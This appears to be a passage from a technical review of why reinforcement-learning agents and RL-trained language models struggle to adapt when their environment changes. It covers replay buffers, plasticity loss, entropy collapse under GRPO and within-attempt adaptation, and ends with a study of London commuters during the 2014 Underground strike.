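After a change, an agent can also collect its first data by acting at random instead of following its old policy. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in a small grid world where the number of available actions grew from three to five to seven, or shrank in the reverse order. Whenever the actions changed, the agent first collected 10,000 steps of experience without using rewards, and from these it learned to represent each action by how it changed the state. It then trained its policy for about three million steps by ordinary reinforcement learning.

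When the set of actions grew, the average return was 0.90 with random data and 0.88 with data from the previous task's policy, a difference within the margin of error. When the set shrank, the average return was 0.80 with random data and 0.67 with the previous policy's data, a large effect for data that made up only about 0.3% of the agent's experience on each task.

However, these returns are averages over all three tasks at the end of training, and much of the difference seems to come from forgetting. With the old policy's data, the agent lost an average of 0.19 on earlier tasks after it trained on later ones, compared with 0.04 for random data. In both versions, the policy later trained on data it collected itself. So the experiment shows that narrow data can produce a poor representation, but it doesn't show that the old policy stopped the agent from finding new behaviour.

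### Outdated experience in the replay buffer

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested recovery in Catch, a game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Agents played on an 8-by-8 grid for 174,000 steps. Halfway through, Luo either reversed the actions, so that left and right swapped, or changed where the reward was. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to perfect play. For each version of DQN, Luo counted how many of 18 runs reached 0.8 at some point after the change:

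| DQN's replay buffer | After the actions reversed | After the reward moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 steps | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| 28,672 steps | 18 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| 100,000 steps, emptied at the change | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The sizes of the buffers explain much of this. At the reversal, the largest buffer contained about 87,000 old steps. Replacing all of them would have taken 100,000 new steps, but the run had only 87,000 left. The smaller buffer held no old experience after 28,672 new steps. Agents that used it took 31,200 steps on average to reach 0.8, compared with 9,600 for agents with an emptied buffer.

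Emptying the buffer didn't change the network or the policy, and the agents still acted randomly 5% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest value under their old estimates. They recovered from the reversal anyway, so neither missing data nor lost plasticity can have been the main obstacle in that case. This is plausible because reversed actions fail at once and the correct one is easy to try.

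The results for the moved reward are less clear. Even with an emptied buffer, four runs never reached 0.8, and only six reached 0.9. Luo didn't reset the network or add good examples, so those failures could have come from missing data, lost plasticity or slow learning.

Luo was mainly studying Disco103, a learning rule found by computer search. With DQN's original buffer, Disco103 seemed to adapt to the reversal far better than DQN. When Luo gave the two methods buffers of the same size, DQN did slightly better. Differences in buffer size can therefore look like differences in how well algorithms adapt.

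Agents without a replay buffer can also fail. When Luo reversed the observations instead of the actions, A2C, an on-policy method with no buffer, finished at 0.33 and Disco103 at 0.99. In a simplified version of Breakout, the final returns after an action reversal were 5.2 for A2C, 5.3 for PPO, which is also on-policy, and 8.8 for Disco103. These returns also depend on how well each method had learned the game before the change.

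### Forgetting what is still correct

Emptying the buffer at the right moment requires knowing when the change happened, and it discards experience that is still correct. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) studied both problems using Wan and colleagues' two-goal test, where the agent practises only near the goal that has lost value.

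With a large buffer, agents kept training on the old reward. DreamerV2, a model-based agent, ended up predicting a reward of about 2.5 at the goal that was now worth 1. With a small buffer, it predicted that reward correctly but forgot the other goal, because experience from the practice zone had replaced everything else in the buffer.

The proposed remedy is to forget locally. When a new sample arrives and the buffer already has enough samples from nearby states, the agent deletes the oldest of those. A separate network, trained on random behaviour at the start, estimates which states are close together. Only agents with this buffer came close to the best possible return after the change and stayed there. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the local buffer held about 30,000 samples, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million.

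In a small grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers also did well for a while. During that period, the new rewards greatly outnumbered the old ones, but the buffers still contained samples from the rest of the grid. Performance fell once those samples had dropped out.

These results are strong evidence that outdated experience and forgetting can each prevent an agent from adapting. But Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in tasks where exploration was easy. Local forgetting wouldn't help an agent discover a shortcut, because the buffer, like Dyna-Q's model, would keep its record of the old wall until the agent returned to that location.

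Old experience can slow an agent's adaptation even when it is accurate. In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026), a learner practised with three simulated robots in turn and spent some of its trials on the earlier ones. More of this replay preserved the old skills better but slowed adaptation to the later robots, and a moderate amount gave the best balance.

### Loss of plasticity

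The precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms that researchers have identified: units that stop responding to any input, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar. The three don't always occur together.

One direct test of plasticity is to assign random labels to a set of inputs and measure how well the network can learn them. The test involves no exploration, so a poor result can't come from missing data. But many studies, including *AltNet*, use the agent's return as a proxy for plasticity, and a low return could have any of the four causes. Slow learning doesn't prove a loss of plasticity either, since ray interference can cause plateaus in a network that has lost none.

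*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated ant had to keep adjusting its gait as the friction of the ground changed. An agent trained with PPO adapted well at first but became worse at adapting over long training. It kept its ability to adapt when the researchers combined a penalty on large weights with *continual backpropagation*, which reinitialises units that contribute little to the network's output.

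PPO learns from fresh data, so outdated experience can't explain the ant's decline. The early recoveries also show that the agent could initially collect the data it needed. However, its policy may have become less random over time, leaving it with narrower data as well as an older network.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) investigated this overlap in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. For continuous actions such as motor forces, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ can collapse during training. Grieco and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a shrinking $\sigma$ produces several known signs of plasticity loss. Gradients grow roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$, and the sharpest curvature of the training objective grows roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$.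 If $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the curvature rises about a hundredfold, so a previously stable learning rate may become far too large.

A simple example shows how this relates to missing data. Suppose the return rises by $b$ for each unit by which the action exceeds $\mu$, plus random noise of size $n$. The policy gradient multiplies each return (measured against a baseline) by

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

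where $a$ is the action. The average result is $b$, whatever $\sigma$ is, but the noise in each sample is about $n/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ shrinks tenfold, the agent needs a hundred times as many samples to estimate the slope equally well. It also stops sampling distant actions. An action one unit from the mean is 2 standard deviations away when $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 20 when $\sigma$ is 0.05.

So for agents of this kind, missing data and lost plasticity are partly the same problem. In their experiments, Grieco and colleagues found that $\sigma$ was related to how much plasticity the agents lost, and they attribute the success of existing remedies to indirect effects on $\sigma$. A softmax policy's updates for rare actions become very small instead of very noisy, but it also learns slowly once it has narrowed.

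In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents with SAC, an off-policy method, on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise in the agent's observations. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, the main cause of failure was unstable value estimates rather than plasticity loss. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, so it can affect even agents that have trained for a fairly short time.

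Most research on plasticity uses abrupt task changes. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks can stay plastic if the change is gradual, and that blending one task into the next reduces the plasticity loss caused by abrupt changes. An agent may therefore lose less plasticity when a motor slowly wears out than when a door suddenly closes.

### Starting fresh

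If the old network were the main problem, resetting it after a change should help. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (Dong, Saint-Germain and daCunha, 2026) provides a weak test of this with three simulated robots that drive to a goal. Each robot has a policy of nine settings, which a language model revises after every round, and a controller that learns to pick actions with Double DQN. Between rounds, the researchers either kept what the controller had learned or reset it.

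In a stable world, keeping what the controller had learned reduced the average cost of reaching the goal, whatever the other settings. In another experiment, the robots' turning became less effective without warning at round 16 of 30. After that change, keeping the controller's learning did not consistently give the smallest increase in cost. One group with reset controllers was sometimes affected less by the change but still took longer to reach the goal. That group also differed in receiving reports from other robots. Robots could also fail many times along the way and still have good final results.

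These results come from only three runs. Each reset erased the network, the optimiser's state and the replay buffer together, so the experiment can't separate plasticity loss from outdated experience.

Dong and colleagues also compared inheriting the old policy with starting fresh, but only in the stable world. After round 5, the language model improved most on average by editing the old policy. After round 20, it did better by starting from a default policy and using the old one as a reference. An old policy can therefore be a useful reference even if it is a poor starting point, although the experiment doesn't show whether this holds after the environment changes.

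### A shortcut that opened with a new goal

In *ATLAS*, Lawlor and Brown (2026) tested an agent of the same name that builds a map of the places it has visited and stores it separately from its information about rewards. In a four-room grid world, one room was locked for the first 100,000 steps. The room then opened and the goal moved inside it. After another 100,000 steps, the goal returned to its original position, but the room stayed open and provided a much shorter route. ATLAS learned to use this route and eventually performed better than in the first phase.

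However, ATLAS hadn't found the shortcut while following a route that already worked. The goal had moved to the room, so ATLAS had to explore there and collected the data it was missing. Lawlor and Brown also restarted random exploration at each switch in this environment. Without these restarts, ATLAS might have missed the shortcut, because its exploration bonus drops to zero once the map predicts enough reward.

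The comparison with DQN, PPO and SAC isn't useful for studying stalls, because those methods never learned their first tasks in the time available and so had no successful policy to get stuck on. In a second maze, ATLAS found a moved goal in only a few thousand steps, but the old behaviour no longer earned rewards there.

### Policy churn

The missing-data explanation assumes that a settled agent keeps making nearly the same choices. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that this is often wrong for agents that learn action values with a neural network. In a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single update changed the highest-rated action in about 10% of states. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Even late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped improving, each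 update changed the highest-rated action in about 5% of states.

Most of these changes are accidental. Each update adjusts the whole network using a few noisy samples, which also shifts estimates for states not in those samples. If two actions have nearly the same estimate, a small shift can swap their order. The effect became much weaker when Schaul and colleagues replaced deep learning with a linear model.

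Churn makes the agent try different actions. Schaul and colleagues removed DQN's random actions after a short initial phase, and training still worked well in many games. They then reduced churn by having the agent act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered the score even when the agent still took random actions. When they also removed the random actions, performance often collapsed.

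A DQN agent may therefore find some alternatives sooner than its rate of random actions would suggest. Churn can also keep the agent's choices consistent for several steps, whereas random actions often cancel each other out. However, churn probably favours actions that the agent already rates almost as highly as the best one. In the corridor maze, an agent that expects 0.3 from the side door and 0 from the new corridor would need a large error in its estimates to rank the corridor higher. Consistent with this, Schaul and colleagues found less churn with a method that widens the gaps between estimates.

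Churn may also have contributed to the forked agents' collapse. Updates kept changing the agents' choices, and the agents had no data from their own actions to correct the bad ones. The Atari games stayed the same throughout, so it is unclear how much churn helps an agent recover from a change.

### How much each cause explains

Outdated experience is the first thing to check when an agent with a large replay buffer finds that its old behaviour no longer works. It accounts for nearly all of DQN's failures after the action reversal in Catch, and for most of its failures after the reward moved. Forgetting matters when the new best behaviour depends on places the agent has stopped visiting, as in the two-goal test.

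Neither explains much when a shortcut opens and the old route still works. An agent with an emptied buffer would refill it with trips along the old route. A fresh network might find the shortcut, but mainly because it would wander at first. Unless the network can generalise from similar situations, it needs data from the new route before it can learn to use it, so missing data is the most likely cause here. The support for this comes mostly from theory and small mazes. None of the neural-network experiments opened a shortcut for a well-trained agent without also changing how it explored.

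Plasticity loss is the hardest explanation to assess. The evidence for it is good when an agent has to adapt repeatedly, as the ant did, but weaker when the environment changes only once. Some of its apparent effect is probably due to missing data, because resets and other remedies can also make an agent act more randomly, which can supply that data. A fair test would try all eight combinations of three interventions (adding good data, emptying the buffer and resetting the network), both after a path closes and after a shortcut opens.

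## Experiments with language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually makes a language model's answers more accurate and less varied. If the model's usual approach then stops working, it may produce too few successful alternatives to learn from, like a maze agent that has settled on one route. But a language model can read an error message and try something else within the same attempt, without further training.

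### Learning from groups of answers

In RLVR, a program checks each answer and typically gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A standard training method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the group's average reward takes the place of the critic's prediction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, give the advantage of answer $i$ as

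$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer (a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage.

If 1 of 16 answers is right, its advantage is 3.9 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. Without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the right answer's advantage would be 0.94, so dividing makes the model learn about four times as much from this rare success.

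If all 16 answers are wrong, they all equal the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. For a problem that the model solves with a probability of 0.001, the chance of this is

$$0.999^{16} \approx 98.4\%$$

On average, the model needs about 63 groups, or 1,000 answers, to get a group it can learn from. If a training run visits each problem only once, the model will probably learn nothing directly from this problem, though practice on other problems may improve its chances.

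GRPO also keeps no estimate of how well the model did in the past. Suppose a model has learned to answer questions with a particular search tool, and the tool stops working. A critic's predicted reward would stay high for a while, so the first failures would fall below it and make the model slightly less likely to call the old tool. In GRPO, if the model calls the old tool in all 16 attempts and they all fail, they all get the same reward, so the update doesn't make the old tool less likely.

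Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, recorded a run that seems to have got stuck this way. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model using Clip-Cov, a variant of GRPO that limits the updates that narrow the policy most. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the model's score on a set of maths problems dropped from 60.8% to 0.2%, and it never recovered. Its answers ran up to the length limit, and only 1% still contained a final answer in the required format. Around the time of the collapse, every answer in most groups received the same reward, so training had little signal to restore the old behaviour. The task hadn't changed, though, and it isn't clear what started the decline.

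### Entropy collapse

*Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall in policy entropy during training. Xu and colleagues measured it in a seven-billion-parameter maths model that wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. Its entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. The curve was similar whether they updated the model once or eight times on each batch, so reusing slightly outdated answers wasn't the main cause.

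*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its entropy fell more slowly, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely option would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%. In practice, most tokens are nearly certain and a minority are real decisions, so the average doesn't show which choices the model stopped making.

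According to Verma, the model's answers became alike and so did their rewards, which removed the differences that GRPO learns from. The run didn't crash, and the reward can look normal when this happens, so it is easy to keep paying for training that no longer has any effect. However, this was a single run, and Verma logged only the first and last values.

Entropy falls because the model trains on answers it sampled itself. These consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, and reinforcing a correct answer makes those tokens even more likely. Correct answers also contain a few unlikely tokens, and reinforcing those would spread the probability out again. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that as entropy falls, the model samples fewer of these unlikely tokens, which weakens the effect that could reverse the decline.

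In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why the wrong answers don't cancel this effect, even though the advantages in a group add up to zero. The model they measured was consistently more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and updates to confident answers change entropy more.

Both groups also prevented the collapse. Luo and colleagues gave extra weight to unlikely tokens in correct answers whenever entropy fell below a target, which kept training stable for thousands of steps, including in a task with tools. Li and colleagues left correct answers out of the update when entropy was too low, and their models improved for up to four times as long before levelling off. These results suggest that narrowing limits learning, although both methods also change which answers the model learns from.

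### Language models in mazes

A fall in entropy could mean that a model has stopped making mistakes, or that it has dropped good alternatives. These are easier to tell apart in a maze than in a mathematical argument. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, on 30,000 example solutions to mazes of 25 to 81 cells, then trained them with RLVR on another 12,000 mazes. The models read each maze as text and wrote a list of moves. Saha and colleagues compared each model before and after RLVR.

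In 1,000 attempts at each of 50 mazes, the models spread their visits less evenly over the cells after RLVR. The entropy of the visited cells fell from 2.34 to 1.81 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.93 to 1.61 for SmolLM3-3B. If these are natural logarithms, the drop for Qwen3-8B is like going from about ten equally visited cells to six.

Part of this is an improvement. In corridor cells, which have only two openings and so leave no real choice, the models were more certain after RLVR, as they should be. To find out whether RLVR had also suppressed good routes, Saha and colleagues blocked certain moves while Qwen3-8B was writing its answer, in 500 mazes:

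| Blocked moves | Solved before RLVR | Solved after RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| All moves into walls ("Legal Only") | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| One move on the shortest path ("Avoid Short Path") | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The Legal Only result is the strongest evidence that RLVR suppressed good alternatives. When moves into walls were blocked, the model from before RLVR solved far more mazes than the RLVR model. Blocking these moves helps the weaker, pre-RLVR model a lot, because the only legal move at a dead end is back, which practically forces it to turn round and try again. But the RLVR model got the same help and benefited less, presumably because it kept taking the same routes.

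Avoid Short Path is closer to a closed path. It blocks at most one move and leaves open a route that is 3.4 steps longer on average. The RLVR model went from 65 solved mazes to 23, a loss of about 65%, while the earlier model went from 38 to 19, a loss of 50%. Saha and colleagues interpret this as reduced exploration of valid routes, but the evidence is weak. The RLVR model still solved slightly more mazes, and given the margins of error, the difference between the two percentage losses could easily be chance.

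The blocked move also forced only one detour, after which the model could return to the shortest path. Neither model trained further, so the test measures how well each handles an unexpected blocked move, not how fast it would learn a new route.

RLVR also made the models better at leaving dead ends. Saha and colleagues tested them in 2,500 positions where the only way to the goal was to reverse the last move. The average probability of reversing rose from 0.7% to 15.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.5% to 16.9% for SmolLM3-3B. In the corridor maze, an agent that walks back from the barrier to the starting junction can choose a route again in the same episode. Better backtracking could therefore partly make up for less variety in the first choice of route.

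The results in mathematics were similar. Two models each continued 200 partly finished solutions 128 times, and another language model grouped the continuations that made the same mathematical step. After RLVR, the average number of different continuations per solution fell by about two for Qwen3-8B and by eight for Gemma 3 12B. But when Saha and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step from another problem, the RLVR versions reached the right answer 4 to 6 percentage points more often than the models had before RLVR.

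### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

The larger dispute is about *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$, it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve at $k=1$ and get worse at larger $k$:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of solving problem A | 30% | 90% |
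| Chance of solving problem B | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often improved a model's success rate on a single try (pass@1) but did not expand the set of problems the original model could solve with many tries, and sometimes shrank it. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

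*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes the shrinkage to interference between problems. The model gets most of its reinforcement from problems it solves early on, and learning those can lower its chances of solving others. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a family of these algorithms can't make progress if the original model never produces a right answer.

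A softmax policy gives every answer some probability, so a model that "never" solves a problem is one that doesn't solve it within a practical number of samples. Training the model on problems of medium difficulty first may make correct answers to harder ones likely enough to appear occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues for this approach because, under standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the problems that most require new ways of reasoning are also the ones that give no training signal.

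Saha and colleagues summarise two other replies from 2026 that question what the fall in pass@k means. Yuan and colleagues compare the fall to overtraining and propose giving more weight to groups with few successes. Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the final answer and found that RLVR models reason correctly more often, though the results for mathematics were mixed. Checking the reasoning matters because a model with enough tries can reach a right answer by bad reasoning or luck, which inflates pass@k for models with varied answers.

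*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also cites studies in which RLVR produced new, more complex skills. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as open. The survey concludes that the outcome depends on the starting point, and that RLVR mostly sharpens what a model can already do but sometimes produces new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

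The evidence that ordinary RLVR often makes rare solutions rarer is stronger than the evidence that it must do so. The first claim matters more when the environment changes. If training has lowered the probability of an alternative solution from 2% to 0.01%, the model will need 10,000 tries on average to produce it, even if nothing prevents the model from learning it once it appears.

### What overall entropy leaves out

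Overall entropy is a poor indicator of how many useful alternatives a model still has. Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six versions of RLVR and found that the versions with higher entropy weren't consistently more accurate. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of a set of maths problems. At the smaller size, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy and finished with some of the lowest entropy. They trained each combination of model size and method only once, so the exact ranking of the methods isn't reliable.

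Part of the explanation is that wrong answers tended to have higher entropy than right ones, so training can lower a model's average entropy just by removing mistakes. A model can also keep its entropy high by making varied errors or by phrasing the same solution in different ways.

Yu and colleagues also grouped the valid solutions by strategy. Wherever they had enough data, the trained models used a smaller effective number of strategies than the original model. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when given many tries, but they call this link exploratory. The number of working strategies seems more relevant than entropy for predicting recovery after a change, though it takes much more work to measure.

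### Further training on a different task

Another way to test whether a trained model has trouble learning is to train it on a second task and compare it with a less-trained model. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, using a fact-checking task that requires combining several sources. They compared a model already trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with the base model without that training. The maths-trained model's score on the new task fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400, while the base model learned the task.

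The task a model trained on first made a large difference to how well it learned the next one. A model that had first trained on physics questions reached 19.9% on the same fact-checking task. In another run, which switched tasks every 200 steps, a model learned fact-checking first and then improved only from 18.5% to 21.1% at best at predicting the output of computer code.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute these failures to lost plasticity. All-fail groups could also explain why the maths-trained model stayed at zero, because when every answer fails, the rewards don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. All-fail groups are less likely to have caused the initial fall, since the score apparently started above zero and dropped during the new training. Training the stuck model on correct answers written by another model would help show whether it mainly lacked data.

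Models did better when Tiwari and colleagues let part of the learning take place in the prompt. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, alternates between improving the model's instructions and updating its parameters, so that its behaviour stays closer to the base model's. After maths training with this method, the model learned fact-checking nearly as well as the base model did. In the run with three tasks, it reached 39.8% on the code task. The varied prompts may also have made the answers more varied, so these results don't show whether missing data or lost plasticity caused the other models to do worse.

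Too much supervised training can have a similar effect. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that models trained too long on example answers became overconfident and improved little in later reinforcement learning. These models improved more after the researchers blended their parameters with those of the base model and reset selected neurons. Overconfidence narrows the data a model generates, but the study also found these models harder to optimise, so the two causes again overlap.

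Learning doesn't always stall when the task changes. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The models kept learning new tasks well when trained on them one after another by reinforcement learning, even though the training updated only a small set of added parameters.

In all these experiments, the second task differed from the first. An experiment closer to the corridor maze would train a model until it relies on one tool, then disable that tool or add a better one and continue training on the same problems.

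### Adapting within a single attempt

A maze agent with a fixed policy has to learn about a barrier over many episodes. A language model can change its approach a few seconds after the first failure, because its policy depends on everything in its context, including error messages. Adapting within an attempt can also help training with GRPO, because if 1 of 16 attempts finds a way round the barrier, the group contains a success that the model can learn from.

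Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how well models do this when they work on a computer by typing commands. An automated process looked for an assumption behind a successful solution, such as that a certain folder was writable, then changed the computer so that the assumption no longer held. The researchers kept a changed task only if the original solution now failed and another one worked. They didn't tell the models about the change. These are the percentages of tasks that models solved on the first try:

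| Task set | Seven models, original | Seven models, changed | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endless Terminals | 84.1 | 53.4 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| TB-Lite | 63.6 | 37.6 | 93.2 | 71.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 88.8 | 79.7 |

Strong models can therefore get past most, but far from all, of these obstacles without parameter updates. Skill at the original task didn't guarantee adaptability. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash started lower, at 89.4%, but dropped only to 74.2%.

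The models often saw evidence of the change but didn't work out what it meant, and the weaker ones tended to repeat the failed approach and give up early. Telling the models what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. *STT-Arena* (2026) also describes models repeating failed approaches in tasks where conditions change partway through. In one example, a model kept retrying a route after it became blocked.

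Models adapt less well when a failure is hard to detect or the alternative takes many steps. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) blocked some of the tools that models needed for tasks with many steps. Accuracy fell sharply when only the longest sequence of tools still worked. Silent failures were especially harmful because when a tool returned a wrong value without an error message, the model had little reason to change its plan and often used the value in later steps.

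When a change opens a shortcut, an agent gets even less warning, but a language model may notice a new tool because its instructions often list the available ones. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a tool was renamed in the instructions. A model trained on examples tended to call the old name, while a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes used the new one. This result goes against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models more rigid than other training does.

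Agents can also form habits by learning from their context. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared agents that kept earlier experience in their context with agents that updated their parameters. Agents with experience in their context looked around less in a simulated science laboratory, and in a database task they increasingly submitted a final query without first trying it on the data. These shortcuts save time while the environment stays the same, but they remove some of the checks that would reveal a change. One of the methods that updated parameters also reduced these checks.

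Training can improve a model's ability to adapt within an attempt. Singh and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores on both original and changed tasks but left a significant gap between the two. Adding changed environments to the training data improved results on changes the model hadn't seen. A model trained this way may learn a general habit of investigating failures, which could help even if its first choice of approach has become very predictable.

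### Rolling back to an earlier model

Verma tried to prevent entropy collapse in the search agent with a constant entropy bonus, but couldn't find a setting that worked. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, and a large one made the model's output incoherent. Verma attributes this to changes in the pressure towards collapse during training, which make a constant bonus too weak at some times and too strong at others.

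Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, used a bonus only after a collapse. They trained a model with nine billion parameters to research questions using web searches and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Monitor entropy and the quality of the answers, and raise an alarm if entropy drops sharply while quality stays flat over several checks.
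2. Go back to a copy of the model from before the collapse.
3. Continue training from there with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

After training resumed from the step-20 checkpoint, entropy eventually recovered and the model did better on test questions than it had in the original run. A low-entropy policy is a particular problem in long search tasks, because an early choice of what to search for determines what the model can find later.

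The improvement may not come from the bonus, because Tang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate by a quarter at the same time and compared only one resumed run with one original run, over about five steps. Repeating the rollback with only the lower learning rate would help separate the two effects, as would running each version several times. Such comparisons are slow, since collecting the answers alone can take more than half an hour per step.

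Rollback might also help after the environment changes. An earlier copy of the model has spent less time learning the old behaviour, and in the two-route calculation, recovery time falls in proportion. But the model would also lose any useful skills it had learned since then, and Tang and colleagues tested rollback only on an unchanged task.

### Evolution strategies compared with GRPO

Evolution strategies search differently, by scoring many slightly altered copies of the whole model. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared them with GRPO using the same amount of computation. Three models trained on school-level maths problems, and a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, on harder ones. The table gives average scores in percent, with pass@1 first and pass@32 second:

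| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO always gave the best score for a single answer, and evolution strategies gave the best score for 32 answers. Ba and colleagues plotted entropy for one run, in which it fell substantially under GRPO and changed little under evolution strategies.

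Evolution strategies have only a small advantage over GRPO at 32 answers, and part of it may come from guessing. The tests for the first three models include two multiple-choice sets, and with four options, 32 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. On the other four tests, evolution strategies still lead by about 1 to 3 points on average, so guessing doesn't explain the whole advantage. Evolution strategies also made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse at giving a single right answer.

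Ba and colleagues found that combining evolution strategies with GRPO can give a better compromise between pass@1 and pass@32. When they trained the DeepSeek model with evolution strategies for the first half of training and GRPO for the second, pass@1 rose to 52.3% and pass@32 to 79.2%, the highest pass@32 of any method they tried.

Evolution strategies may keep more alternatives available because they can improve a policy without directly reinforcing the tokens it already favours. This version also keeps the size of the random changes fixed, so the search distribution doesn't narrow around a solution as it does in natural evolution strategies. But the method still depends on differences in reward. If a tool stops working and every altered copy of the policy keeps calling it, all the copies get the same score and provide no learning signal, as in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails.

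## Observations of commuters, animals and deployed systems

A two-day strike on the London Underground led a small share of regular commuters to change their route and keep the new one, which suggests they had been overlooking a better route. In laboratory tasks, people also hold on to false beliefs about options they avoid. But when a path closes, people and rats find another one far sooner than a policy-gradient agent that has converged. Less evidence exists about deployed AI systems, because most stop learning before release.

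### The 2014 London Underground strike

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card data, which record where and when passengers enter and leave the network, to find out whether commuters returned to their usual journeys afterwards. The sample contained 18,113 people who, from 19 January to 15 February, travelled in the morning rush hour on every non-strike working day and at least one strike day. Each person's usual journey was the one between the entry and exit stations they had used most before the strike.

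If commuters had already found their best route, a two-day closure shouldn't have changed it. Some people change their plans in any fortnight, so Larcom and colleagues compared the change among affected commuters with the change among everyone else. The cards don't show where passengers change trains, which makes it hard to tell who was affected. They therefore tried several definitions, including these three:

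| Who counts as affected | Extra fall in use of the old journey | Extra switchers among people who had never varied their journey | Extra fall in travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made a different journey during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points | 1.2% |
| Usual entry or exit station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points | 0.5% |
| Travel time changed by 20% or more during the strike | 2.1 points | 1.2 points | 0.5% |

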